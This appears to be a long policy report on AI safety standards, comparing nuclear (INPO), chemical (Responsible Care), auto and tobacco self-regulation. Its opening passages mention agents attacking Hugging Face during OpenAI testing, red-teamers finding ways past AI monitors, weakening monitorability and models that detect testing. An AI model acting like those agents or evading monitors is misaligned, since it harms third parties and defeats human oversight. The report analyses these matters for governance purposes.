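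A safety standard can require staff to pause a test after an alert until they know what happened. The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for such a rule, since OpenAI had carried on testing despite several warnings. Writing the rule doesn't require a theory of why the agents did it, and an inspector could check the alert records to see whether staff had paused the test.

Certifying a monitoring system, like certifying a model, requires some way of knowing that it works. The monitor is typically another frontier model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor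 are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

An inspector could at least run a drill by hiding, say, 100 examples of known bad behaviour among an agent's ordinary work, then counting how many the monitor caught and timing how long staff took to respond. This would add a performance standard to a process standard, and anyone could understand the result. The drill would reveal little about kinds of bad behaviour that nobody had thought to include, so the inspector would also need people to look for new ways past the monitor, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

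### Formal routes and their speed

Formal standards bodies have mostly chosen process standards too. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. It applies to a hospital that buys a scheduling tool as well as to a frontier developer, and it does not define what makes a model dangerous. ISO usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard.

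In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes AI standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, and later that year CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to get the main texts ready by the end of 2026. National standards bodies nominate the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. The committee's main task is to write standards for high-risk uses such as hiring, so meeting the deadline would still have left most questions about frontier models open.

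The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models fills part of that gap. Independent experts drafted it in a little over nine months, with comments from companies and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, give the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The company still sets its own levels of acceptable risk. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

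California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for better rules later. It is still unsettled how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

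A voluntary standard can matter in court even if no law refers to it. US judges decide negligence by what was reasonable, which may be stricter than what was usual. In 1932 a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though many other tugboats had none. The court reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI standards could affect negligence cases by helping to show which precautions are reasonable.

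AISI's estimates of AI hacking ability show how quickly a score written into a standard would go out of date. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about four times longer in the nine months it took to write the EU code, and about 200 times longer in the three years of a typical ISO project. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months. A rule to test every new model and report serious incidents would last much longer than a rule based on a particular score.

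AISI may soon offer something more specific. According to Inc. Russia, its leaders promised draft voluntary standards within weeks in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026. The standards would cover monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. AISI's leaders noted that developers now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether developers stay within those limits.

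### Could AI have a factor of safety?

AI developers could build in a safety margin, like the boiler engineers' factor of five, by adding safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. But they would need to measure how close a model is to that level, and each available method has faults.

The EU bases its threshold on training compute, which is easy to count and known before the model exists. However, better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. A developer could use a fifth of the threshold amount and still build a more dangerous model than last year's.

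Task length is closer to the danger itself. Suppose that experts agreed a model would be dangerous once it could carry out attacks that take a human 40 hours. With a factor of five, the developer would have to act at eight hours. A boiler's margin stays the same if the owner keeps the pressure steady, but each new model uses up some of this one. The time it buys is

*months of warning = doubling time × log₂(factor of safety)*

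A fivefold margin lasts about 19 months if ability doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, and about 11 months at the faster rate it estimated three months later. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. If the test underestimates the model's ability, the margin is smaller from the start.

Pistillo suggests that companies act when a model has acquired some of the smaller skills it would need to do something dangerous. Standards bodies would agree on a list of these skills, perhaps after the Frontier Model Forum had produced a first version. AISI already divides The Last Ones into nine milestones, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, so a rule might require stronger safeguards once a model reaches the fifth. This approach is probably the most practical of the three, because outsiders could check it and it doesn't depend on a forecast.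 It would fail if a model gained the last few skills all at once, or found a way to do the dangerous thing without the listed skills.

Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is also a kind of margin. If METR is right that the July models had crossed it while the risk was still low, the threshold worked as intended, since a warning should come before the danger. It helps only if the company accepts that it has crossed the threshold and acts in response.

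None of these gauges measures what a model is inclined to do. Nobody can say that a model is five times less deceptive than a dangerous one, and models that can tell when they are being tested make such a scale harder to build. For now, developers can keep a safety margin only in a model's capabilities and in its access, for instance by withholding passwords and an internet connection. Either kind of margin makes the product less useful, and a company that keeps a wide one may lose customers to a rival with a narrower one.

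## Getting members to comply: nuclear power and chemicals compared

Every frontier AI company would benefit if its rivals kept wide safety margins, and would benefit a little more if its own were narrow. A joint body can therefore write a sensible standard and still achieve nothing, if its members narrow their margins anyway. American nuclear operators and chemical companies each set up a programme to police themselves after a disaster, and researchers have studied these two programmes more closely than most. Nuclear plants became much safer. Members of the chemical programme seem to have cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out, and perhaps more slowly.

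### The cost of a shared reputation

After a bad accident, customers and voters often can't tell careful companies from careless ones, so they blame the whole industry. Each company therefore suffers only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

Suppose a disaster at any one of six equal companies would cost the group $60 billion in lost business. One company could spend $200 million on a safety measure that lowers its chance of causing the disaster by one percentage point. This is worth $600 million to the industry. But the company would bear only a sixth of the loss, so the measure is worth only $100 million to it, and it has no financial reason to adopt it. The other five can make the same calculation. An industry body could stop this free riding by making sure that skipping the measure costs a company at least another $100 million, for instance in fines or insurance premiums.

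A code of conduct without penalties has two further weaknesses, which Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that the code attracts companies with bad records, which can use membership to look like everyone else, while companies with good records gain little from joining. Moral hazard means that a company makes less effort once membership protects it, since it can adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe such a code as a "smoke screen" and add that after an accident, a member can cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice.

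### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve had stuck in the same way at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a similar reactor, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the crew at Three Mile Island.

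The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it hurt the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985, and American utilities stopped ordering new plants. A presidential commission said the industry should set and police its own standards and also meet stricter federal ones. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

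The standard history of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that the worst-run of them could ruin the rest. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, they had mostly kept to themselves, and many ran a reactor much as they would a coal-fired power station.

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described its methods in detail. INPO then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. It worked roughly like this:

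1. Every two years, a team of about 20 people studies a plant's data for two weeks and spends two more weeks on site. About a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection.
2. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers get the report.
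3. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.
4. The plant draws up a plan to fix its problems. INPO watches the weakest plants more closely, and other utilities may lend them staff.

Rees's book describes this as "management by embarrassment", but utilities also have a financial reason to comply. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants. NEIL can see INPO's grades and charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover, though by 2011 none had tried.

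INPO also shares lessons from its inspections without naming the plants, much as airlines pool flight data. It can attract good engineers because it matches the industry's salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

The public sees almost none of this. In 1985 a group of industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, and the utilities refused. Campaigners spent nine years in court trying to get INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost. INPO defends the secrecy by arguing that plant staff will speak freely only in private.

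### The Peach Bottom affair

INPO faced its hardest test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert lists 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman that standards were unacceptably low. INPO found the company's response inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and sent more letters.

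Night-shift workers continued to sleep on duty. On at least two occasions, three of the four people in the control room were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, and other operators played video games. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down.

It is unclear how much credit INPO deserves for the order. The National Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the order. But Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, says the NRC acted after validating information in the first phase of its own investigation. Victor Stello ran the NRC's staff, so he had reason to stress the agency's role, but he was also in a position to know what led to the order.

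INPO clearly had more influence afterwards. It convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant. On 11 January 1988 Pate sent the company another critical letter. John Austin, Philadelphia Electric's president, had to pass it on to the NRC, and wrote in his covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later. Other executives also lost their jobs. Three Mile Island Alert (2019) quotes INPO's description of the plant as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

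Utilities took this as proof of INPO's power, and it probably did make later warnings more effective. But INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric for more than two years without getting the operators to stay awake, and the company's managers lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant. The NRC's fine was the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, but it was small compared with the roughly $250 million that the shutdown cost.

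### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors improved a great deal after 1980. The figures below are approximate.

| Indicator | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running, at the median reactor | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total radiation dose to workers, per reactor (person-rem) | 790 | 330 | 120 |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% | 66% | 88% |

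Starting in 1980 exaggerates the improvement in radiation doses, because crews were then working in radioactive areas to make changes that the NRC had required after Three Mile Island. Those changes are also the main alternative explanation for the plants' improvement. The NRC ordered better control rooms, instruments and training, and stationed inspectors at the plants. Operators also gained experience, the permanent closure of several troubled reactors in the 1990s raised average performance, and competition in electricity markets rewarded plants that ran without interruption.

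Nobody can separate these causes properly, because every US nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. Rees had unusually good evidence of how INPO worked, much of it from a government-owned utility that had to release its documents, but this evidence can't show what would have happened without INPO. The timing and the Peach Bottom affair make it likely that INPO helped, though it is much less likely that INPO would have done so well without the NRC.

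Some critics thought INPO's success made the NRC too lax. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. The advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. A slow leak of cooling water, which contains boric acid, had eaten through nearly six inches of steel. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that only about a quarter of an inch of metal was left, and that a break could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection of the lid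 because of the cost and the pressure to restart quickly.

Existing knowledge was enough to prevent this. The NRC had warned operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988, and INPO's teams had visited Davis-Besse regularly for two decades. INPO works through a plant's managers, so it is weakest when they have stopped looking for problems and its inspectors miss them too. The NRC did no better. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002.

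### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it compulsory for its members.

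The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. One code required continuing reductions in waste, which a company could in theory meet by using less paper in its offices. Members graded themselves once a year and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes.

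King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the emissions that US factories must report to the EPA, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they calculated, for each plant and year:

*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type*

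Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose, were also more likely to join. The companies therefore had mixed motives for joining.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, which limited this second test. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that Responsible Care made pollution worse, and more confident that it had not helped. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990.

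Companies choose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes more attractive to the company. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for a reason unrelated to how much that plant pollutes.

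They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of average reductions. The draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, showed increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the calculation. The evidence that members did no better than non-members is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse.

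The results for accidents were different. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, also showed a fall, but one less than a quarter as large. The results for accidents probably differ from those for pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A company that already wants to avoid a problem may need only advice from other members.

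The National Commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably, citing executives of leading firms who pressed laggards at industry meetings. They may have done so, but King and Lenox's results suggest that this pressure did little to reduce pollution, at least in the early years.

### After outside certification

King and Lenox's research may have helped to change the programme. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving it. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, approved outside certification in 2002. When the Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association told the newspaper that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members had to get a certificate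 from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

Third-party certification doesn't seem to have made much difference in the chemical industry. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no measurable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no measurable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

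The accident result is easier to explain. A draft of that study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), found no significant safety advantage for members after 1995, perhaps because other companies had caught up. For pollution, the problem may be that auditors checked that a company had a management system, and even an excellent system can have modest targets. An AI standard that certifies only how a developer organises its work could have the same problem.

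### Do the nuclear conditions hold for AI?

Nuclear operators had several advantages that chemical companies lacked, and frontier AI companies have few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear operators, 1980s | Chemical companies before 2005 | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little competition | Yes, mostly local monopolies | No | No |
| One accident hurts everyone | Yes, severely | Yes, mainly through public opinion | Probably |
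| A regulator behind the body | Yes, it could close a plant | Only for breaches of the law, not of the code | Not in the US |
| Insurance tied to membership | Yes | No | No |
| Regular inspection by outsiders | Yes | No | Only by invitation |

Competition is probably the biggest difference. In the 1980s most utilities had a territory to themselves and could recover reasonable costs from their customers, so a plant that spent more on training didn't lose business to one that spent less. Many states introduced competition in the late 1990s and INPO survived, which suggests that a monopoly isn't strictly necessary. But electricity is the same whoever makes it, so an engineer visiting from another utility could learn how a plant scheduled its maintenance without finding out how to win over its customers.

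An AI company has much more to fear from a visiting rival than a nuclear plant operator does. Offshore drilling had a milder form of the same problem. Michael Bromwich, the federal official who regulated offshore drilling after the BP spill, warned that an oil industry version of INPO might fail if inspections revealed companies' technical secrets. A frontier AI body could employ its own inspectors or borrow them from independent evaluators, but it would lose some of the benefit of INPO's visits, because INPO's visitors took good ideas back to their own plants.

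Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the AI race distorts some kinds of safety work more than others. Companies compete to stop models from making things up because customers notice when it happens, but customers don't notice a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. The chemical industry similarly made more progress on the accidents that hurt members directly than on the pollution that mostly hurt others.

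Good intentions would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose six developers each have a dangerous model, all of them want only to benefit humanity, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one will release its model. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse, a term from philosophy, and sees it as a reason for developers to check each other's decisions.

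### Are AI risks collective?

Trout compares AI with nuclear power mainly because the risks of a major AI accident are "largely collective". The Three Mile Island accident harmed utilities that had nothing to do with it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for years.

Some early evidence suggests that AI developers also share a reputation. Australia announced rules for the AI industry after an incident that involved only OpenAI. But an AI company's customers can switch to a competitor, whereas most households in 1979 could not change their electricity supplier. A developer with a better safety record might therefore gain from a rival's accident, as long as the accident did not cause a general backlash. If so, it would have less reason to help the rival improve.

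A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out in court. Trout recounts that other nuclear operators pressed the two sides to settle. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who share a fishing ground can protect it only by catching fewer fish, whereas an industry that shares a reputation can also protect it with public relations. If a body inspects its members but never publishes anything, outsiders cannot tell whether it is improving safety or managing public relations.

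### Insurance as an enforcer

Trout proposes a law that requires the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as the utilities did with NEIL. The mutual could inspect its members, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Since members would pay for each other's disasters and vote for the mutual's board, each would have a reason to watch its rivals and some say over what they did. The law would bar a company from using an insurer it alone owned, because that would amount to insuring itself.

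Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. The company did not fund the research, but it could profit from interest in such schemes. Even so, he includes nuclear history that is partly awkward for his case. Commercial insurers already covered nuclear operators against claims from the public, but this did not prevent the 1979 meltdown. From 1975 the law also required every operator to help pay for a very large accident at any other plant, though only after it happened. Operators still did not set up INPO until after the meltdown.

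Sceptics doubt that insurance makes companies more careful. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, and insurers that compete for customers may charge too little or accept box-ticking in place of real precautions. A mutual with no competitors would have no rivals to undercut, but it would still have to price disasters that have never happened, for products that change every few months. Trout draws precedents from insurance against cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, but insurers have often excluded the worst cases of such risks, which are the ones this scheme is meant to cover.

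Financial incentives alone might not change developers' behavior much. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep that much cash in reserve. If he is right, a discount on premiums won't slow them down either. Threatening to withdraw cover might slow them down if no developer could legally operate without it. A government would have to be willing to enforce that requirement, just as NEIL's and INPO's authority depended on the NRC.

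### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would not transfer to AI.

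Some of these objections matter less for a body like INPO than for arms control. INPO never had to search for secret reactors, and a frontier AI body could begin with a handful of well-known companies. The utilities were not natural partners and learned to cooperate after an accident frightened them, so the AI companies' rivalry today doesn't prove that they could never cooperate. Trout hopes the AI companies will act before a disaster, and thinks the Frontier Model Forum may be the start of a similar body, though with "a very long way to go".

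The objection about technology is harder to answer. American reactors came in a few designs, stayed in one place and ran for decades. INPO's inspectors could recognise a well-run plant because they had seen many plants run well and badly. No one has comparable experience with frontier models. An AI inspectorate could still grade ordinary management questions, such as who can override a safety decision. Operators sleeping at Peach Bottom and OpenAI missing warnings before the attack on Hugging Face were both failures of management.

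## Joint bodies used to delay safety or exclude rivals, and antitrust law

The nuclear and chemical programmes fell short mainly by doing too little. A joint body can also make things worse if its members use it to delay a safety measure they don't want to pay for, or to keep a competitor's product off the market. US courts have dealt with both kinds of case, and the resulting law now affects what AI companies are willing to do together.

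### Carmakers and smog

Around 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began to work out how Los Angeles smog forms. Sunlight acts on unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, mostly from car exhaust, and produces ozone, which irritates the lungs. Pop History Dig's *History of Smog* reports that Ford told a county official in 1953 that exhaust fumes dispersed quickly and did not cause an air pollution problem.

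The carmakers soon started a joint research programme through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In July 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls. The agreement also set up a subcommittee to exchange technical data. This sharing resembled the chemical companies' work on emergency vents. But according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), the carmakers also agreed that none would publish its development data or offer a device to the public unless all the others consented.

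A rule that companies must all agree before any of them adopts a safety device lets the slowest company delay the rest. Suppose four carmakers could first fit a new device to their 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965 models, respectively. If each decides for itself, some cars have the device in 1961, and a regulator can ask the other three companies why they are slower. If all four have to agree, the last one can hold the others back until 1965, and the regulator may never learn that an earlier date was possible. A company that expects a veto also has less reason to pay for the research.

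On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. One of its main examples was positive crankcase ventilation, a device that burns gas that has leaked past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing beneath them. Older cars vented this gas into the air. The device cost the buyer $5 to $10 and dealt with about a quarter of a car's hydrocarbon emissions. General Motors offered it on 1961 cars for California. The department alleged that the industry could have fitted it nationwide to 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963. Fifteen states made the same charge in 1970, and the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) also alleges that at least some manufacturers had been willing to go ahead sooner.

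TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports another allegation, that car executives said it would be "technologically impossible" to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models and changed their minds only after outside companies had developed similar devices. The government also accused the carmakers of using their agreement to hold down what they paid for outsiders' patents. Under the arrangement described in the states' complaint, the carmakers would appraise each patent jointly, and if one of them got a licence, the others had to get equally good terms, so an inventor in effect faced a single buyer.

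The carmakers denied wrongdoing. The federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the kind of joint research the government wanted.

The case never came to trial because in October 1969 a judge approved a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without any finding of guilt. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) gives his reasons: a grand jury had spent 18 months on the matter without indicting anyone, the government's theory was "novel and unadjudicated", and the decree gave the government nearly everything it could have won at trial. Critics such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were furious that the companies had avoided a public hearing of the evidence.

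The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced it with a looser version in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The new version let carmakers do lawful research together and file joint statements with regulators, but still barred them from agreeing to delay a device or restrain each other's decisions about when to install it. It expired after five years.

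Dozens of states, cities and other plaintiffs also sued, and many wanted the carmakers to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. Judge Manuel Real dismissed these cases in 1973. He called the companies' joint efforts "less than spectacular", but held that antitrust law exists to protect competition and that courts can't use it as a general remedy for air pollution. ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records that an appeals court also ruled against 22 states and other plaintiffs.

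No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired to delay exhaust controls. They might have moved slowly anyway, because few buyers would pay more for a cleaner exhaust. But the rule requiring every company's consent removed the chance that one would move first. S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control in Los Angeles, complained in 1964 that the joint agreement seemed to guarantee that no manufacturer would "break ranks". Once outsiders had working devices, the industry found that it could fit exhaust controls a year earlier.

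### The cigarette companies' research committee

The evidence against the tobacco companies is much stronger, because a judge heard it at trial. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and announcing the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. The committee hired a well-known cancer scientist as its scientific director and appointed a board of outside scientists to award its grants.

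The US government sued the companies in 1999. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for decades. She found "overwhelming evidence" against the industry in a 1,742-page opinion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris*, she treated the research committee as part of the "enterprise" through which the companies had carried out the fraud.

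The committee let the companies answer each damaging study by saying that the question was still open and that they were paying scientists to settle it. Most of its grants went to general research on cancer and other diseases, and few went to testing whether smoking caused them. Lawyers chose some projects, bypassing the scientific board, partly to find expert witnesses for lawsuits. Evidence also pointed to a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to study the biological effects of smoking in their own laboratories, although some broke it.

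Many scientists who took the committee's money did honest work and published it. The problem lay in the choice of questions, so checking their papers would not have exposed it. The Health Effects Institute has some protection against this, because neither of its main funders controls the committee that picks the research.

Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* does not apply to the Council for Tobacco Research, which the companies had agreed to dissolve when they settled with the states in 1998.

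Unlike the tobacco companies, frontier AI companies have several leaders who openly say their products could be dangerous. The companies could still help delay regulation by citing an unfinished joint research programme as a reason to put off a law.

### How two committee members hurt a competitor

A standards committee can damage a single company even when the standard is sound. ASME's boiler code requires a heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible point on the gauge. Without one, the boiler can run dry and explode. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In the mid-1960s a company called Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what happened next:

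1. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.
2. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for the boiler insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. James and Hardin drafted a question about time delays that they expected to get an unfavourable answer.
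3. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the question to ASME, whose staff routinely forwarded it to Hardin.
4. Hardin wrote the answer and treated it as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it out on ASME's letterhead.
5. The answer said that a device with a delay gave "no positive assurance" against the water falling to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

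The answer was also bad engineering. If the water falls an inch a minute and the device waits 30 seconds, mounting it half an inch higher makes up for the delay.

By the time Hydrolevel asked for a correction, James had become chairman of the subcommittee. ASME wrote in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but it ended the letter with a warning that James had suggested, and Hydrolevel continued to have trouble selling its device. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. It never found out that James had helped write the original question. That became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had sold everything for salvage value except the lawsuit.

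The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme. Customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and ASME had put James and Hardin in a position to use that reputation. Justice Blackmun reasoned that an association liable only for acts it had approved would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees were doing. ASME eventually paid $4.75 million.

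A standards body can't exclude everyone with a stake in the result, because the people who know a product best often work for a company that sells it. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) treats their participation as ethical if the committee balances the different interests and everyone discloses their own. Disclosure would have helped Hydrolevel, as would a rule barring anyone who helps write a question from writing the answer. An AI standards body would need similar rules, because most people who know how to train a frontier model work for one of the developers or recently did.

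### A packed vote on plastic conduit

Conduit is the pipe that protects electrical wiring in a building. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. Around 1980 the code approved steel conduit but not plastic. Indian Head, a manufacturer of plastic conduit, proposed that the code accept plastic as well. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, so it needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

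Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited about 230 new members to vote against the proposal to approve plastic conduit. The recruits included the wife of a sales director, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them when to vote. There was a real safety question about whether plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a fire, but the recruits had not come to weigh the evidence. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

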